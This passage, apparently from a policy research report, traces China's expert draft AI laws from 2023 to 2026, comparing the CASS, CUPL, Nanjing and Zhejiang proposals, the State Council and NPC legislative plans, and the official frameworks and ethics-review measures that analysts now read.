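His other comments from 2023 do not show what he thought of the CASS draft. The Wire China introduced its interview with him by referring to his July paper and the new generative AI rules. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* cites a Foreign Policy comment in which he argued that Western governments had much to learn from how Beijing regulates the technology. That comment is about Chinese regulation in general, and it would be wrong to present it as his opinion of the draft.

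By August 2024, Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared foreign concerns about extreme risks. He cited a 2021 paper warning that AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. One of its authors, Gao Wen, is a leading computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo. Sheehan also cited public warnings by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a British summit in November 2023. He did not cite the Model AI Law as evidence or explain why he left it out, so the omission does not show what he thought of the draft.

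The most important document in Sheehan's survey came from the Communist Party, whose leaders called in July 2024 for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological risks, so Sheehan concluded that it referred to large-scale threats to the public rather than political content. He could not tell which threats the leaders had in mind or what they would require companies to do about them.

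## Later versions, a rival draft and a national law that did not arrive, 2024–2026

For seven months, foreign readers had only the CASS team's text. On 16 March 2024 a second group of scholars published its own expert draft at a conference. The group's leader was Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), who also sat on the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. CSET published an English translation of the draft in May.

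### A rival draft without permits

The CUPL draft has 96 articles and places lighter obligations on companies. It has no negative list, so nobody would need a permit before building a risky product, and it does not create a new AI agency. Article 95 exempts free, open-source models entirely. A student who posted such a model online would have no obligations under the draft, whereas version 1.0 of the CASS text seemed to require a filing and regular audits.

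The strictest rules cover "critical AI systems", which companies would have to register with the government and test every year for safety and security. Under Article 50, these include AI in critical information infrastructure, systems with a large effect on human life or freedom, and foundation models above an unspecified level of computing power, size or use. Article 77 adds duties for developers of general AI, which the draft defines as a system with broad cognitive abilities that works in many fields. They would have to keep it safe through "value alignment", which means making it act in line with human values, and carry out regular safety reviews and report them to the government.

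This addresses frontier risk more directly than Article 43 of the CASS draft, which took no account of a model's size. But the open-source exemption would let a company train a model large enough to count as critical, release it free of charge and fall outside the law. This gap is large because many leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-source.

In a May 2025 essay, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised, Zhang Linghan and her colleague He Jiaxin proposed a narrower exemption. It would cover only non-profit models whose developers disclose more than the weights (the numbers that training produces), publish risk assessments and guard against misuse. Concordia AI, which writes the newsletter, doubted that anyone could yet monitor or repair a model after others had downloaded it.

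Concordia AI had compared the two drafts soon after the second appeared. AI Safety in China concluded that the CUPL draft favoured development more than the CASS one, but that its rules on critical systems and value alignment suggested "some concern with frontier AI risks". CSET's introduction to the translation by Zhang and colleagues instead highlighted the rules on who is liable when someone misuses an AI tool, and the permission to train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

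After March 2024 nobody could fairly cite either text as *the* Chinese view, because established scholars disagreed about whether companies should need permission in advance, whether China needed a new regulator and whether the law should cover free models. The points on which they agreed are better evidence of a shared view, though only between two groups of legal scholars with no power to make law. Both drafts give extra duties to developers of at least some foundation models and require safety assessments of riskier systems.

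### Version 2.0 and the drafters' own English

The CASS team published version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, a month after the rival CUPL draft, and kept the negative list. Six days later, *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog*, issue 262 of Ding's (2024) ChinAI newsletter, linked to a comparison of versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The comparison was useful because version 1.1 had attracted almost no attention in English, but it covered only the CASS team's own drafts. Concordia AI's comparison with the CUPL draft was more helpful to readers who wanted to know how far other Chinese experts agreed.

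The drafters had also begun to address foreign readers directly, and put their multilingual edition of version 3.0 on Zenodo, an open research repository. Zhou and colleagues use the phrase "risk-calibrated licensing" in its English description, presumably for the permit system. The phrase is clearer than "negative list", but it makes the system sound more risk-based than it was, at least in version 1.0, which also counted a product's economic importance as a reason to require a permit.

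Zhu Yue and Wang Wei (who publishes in English as Wayne Wei Wang), two of the thirty people listed as authors of version 3.0, also worked on the 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. That year Zhu was also first author of a Policy Forum article in *Science*. His co-authors included Zhou Hui and Alibaba's Fu Hongyu, who is also listed as an author of version 3.0. Any support a foreign reader found in these publications for the Model AI Law's approach therefore came partly from its own drafters.

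A broader group signed the Science article, including Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing. According to AI Safety in China, the article argued that China's rules help innovation because they focus on AI service providers and exempt scientific research and the release of open-source models. It called for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a single AI law. It also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommended more caution with frontier ones.

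This is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, which exempted neither research nor open-source models. Zhou Hui may have changed his mind by 2025 or accepted a compromise with about nine colleagues and competitors.

### What version 3.0 added

The CASS team published version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. The most important addition for safety is Article 70, which protects whistleblowers. It covers people who report possible major harm, security risks or breaches of the law, including, for example, deliberately distorting a security assessment. Companies that develop, provide or use AI would need an internal system for such reports, and the government departments in charge of AI would need their own channel. The article forbids retaliation and sets penalties for it.

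Suppose a manager deletes failed tests from the assessment that a company sends to the regulator. Under version 1.0, the regulator might never have found out, because it relied heavily on companies' own reports. Under Article 70, an engineer who had seen the original results could, at least in principle, report the manager without losing their job.

The team also gave more space to ethics. Article 49 requires public bodies that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics reviews, and the draft encourages outside organisations to do these reviews for smaller companies without an ethics committee. Article 24 requires the government to review its rules and change or abolish those that hold back innovation or weaken safety.

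The copyright terms favour developers of open-source models, a category that the draft now defines. Article 21 lets them train on copyrighted material found online without asking permission, unless the creator opts out. Article 81 shields companies from copyright liability under certain conditions.

In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI called the whistleblower clause the most notable improvement but judged that the new version "did not significantly refine" the earlier proposals on safety and governance. It suggested that the drafters might have thought those proposals sufficient. That is possible, but the drafters rewrote the copyright rules, so frontier safety was probably not their priority in 2025.

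The newsletter also noted that Article 70 resembled provisions in draft AI legislation in California, and called this a sign of "potential mutual learning". The resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because any lawmaker who relies on companies to test their own products has a reason to protect employees who report that the results are false.

### Whether China dropped its AI law

Secondary sources disagree about whether China abandoned the national AI law in 2025 or kept it under study. Much of the confusion comes from treating the annual plans of the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee as one document.

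| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The plan includes an AI law in preparation, as in 2023 | The March work report does not mention the law; the plan has a general entry for legislative projects on AI's healthy development |
| 2025 | The plan no longer names an AI law, but promises legislative work on AI's healthy development | The work report promises more research on AI legislation; the plan repeats the general entry |
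| 2026 | The plan lists no AI law, but its preface promises to speed up comprehensive legislation | The work report again promises research on AI legislation |

The State Council removed the named bill in 2025, as AI Safety in China reported. The legislature was already cautious in 2024. Its Standing Committee left the law out of its March work report that year, which led AI Safety in China to question how quickly anyone would draft it. In *May 2025*, an issue of his newsletter on the legislature, Changhao Wei (2025) counted 37 projects scheduled for review that year and did not include AI among their main themes.

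BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* describes a proposal by members of the congress, but its headline attributes the proposal to the congress itself. A group of thirty members can introduce a bill, and by Wei's count members submitted 269 in March 2025. The article also calls the law a "preliminary review project" in the 2025 plan, but the plan's general entry did not commit the legislature to reviewing an AI law.

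Zhang Linghan argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was still evolving and had not stalled. She expected the government to put AI rules into laws it was already revising, issue small, targeted regulations, and work towards a comprehensive law later. As the lead author of a draft law she had reason to be hopeful, but she soon proved right about one of her examples, the Road Traffic Safety Law. The revision that lawmakers reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

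The State Council's plan of 11 May 2026 revived the idea of a comprehensive AI law but included no bill for one. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* translates the whole list, which has 14 bills due to go to the legislature and 28 more in preparation. The bills listed next to the AI law in 2023, on broadcasting and pharmacists, are still in preparation, but the AI law is no longer on the list.

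ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) quotes the new promise on AI but attributes it to the NPC Standing Committee, although the bills it discusses match the State Council's list. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the status of AI legislation more carefully, reporting that it was still under consideration and that no official draft had appeared.

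### More drafts, and a promise in November 2026

In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a third expert draft, only 13 pages long. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compared it with the two earlier drafts. The Nanjing group wanted a short "basic law" of principles, with the details left to later regulations. Unlike version 1.0 of the CASS draft, the Nanjing draft included outright bans on some practices, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors.

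That same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for unified legislation, because a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. But in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported experts' warnings that courts were already struggling without a unified framework. In one case, a Hangzhou court had to use ordinary employment law to rule against a company that fired a worker after telling him AI could replace him.

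Zhejiang University scholars released another draft in October. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft is meant to address companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. These complaints would also be fairly strong objections to the CASS permit system. By then the CUPL group had rejected a negative list and the Nanjing group had chosen a much shorter law, so the CASS approach looked less typical of Chinese legal opinion than it had in 2023.

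On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and work separately on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin added that China still had no unified national AI law. Wang did not endorse any draft, but the description sounds closer to the Nanjing group's plan, a general law with more specific ones alongside it, than to the detailed statute the CASS team wrote.

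Three days later the NPC Standing Committee ended its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the committee had passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and had ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the start of December 2026, China still had no national AI law, more than three years after the first announcement and long past the date Oxford Analytica had forecast.

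### The official texts that analysts read instead

Foreign analysts now have much more official material than in August 2023. Policy has also changed since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that Chinese leaders were newly confident and were encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster while promising better laws. After that, people studying official policy had little reason to start with a scholars' draft from 2023.

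Article 20, which the legislature added in October 2025, is the only AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China pointed out that it creates no binding duties for developers. Article 20 shares its general aims with the Model AI Law and many Chinese policy documents, but it contains none of the CASS team's distinctive proposals.

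The AI Safety Governance Framework is more informative about frontier risk. It comes from TC260, a national standards committee that works with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and reached version 2.0 in 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses these updates to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. It adds that much of the academic debate seems to have had little effect on policy. This is an analyst's impression, since the article doesn't trace where particular provisions came from, but the official texts give little reason to doubt it.

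Concordia AI's focus shifted in the same direction. In September 2026, AI Safety in China ran headlines on the new framework and on the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks. The next month, it listed the expert draft laws under "also".

The framework cannot contain the main CASS proposals because a standards committee has no power to require permits or create a National AI Office. The closest match in binding rules is in ethics review. In April 2026 ten government bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have AI projects reviewed before they begin. Institutions can use outside review centres, much as version 3.0 proposed for small companies, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts.

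Ethics review under the draft measures looks a little like the permit system, because someone has to approve the work in advance, but the reviewers are committees and service centres, not a regulator issuing licences. The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, cites as its basis the law on scientific and technological progress and an earlier official opinion on ethics, which are likelier origins than the Model AI Law.

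Draft rules proposed by the Cyberspace Administration in December 2025 would also have required companies offering AI companions to have a person take over from the AI in dangerous situations, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final rules, issued the following April, dropped this duty and instead require companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
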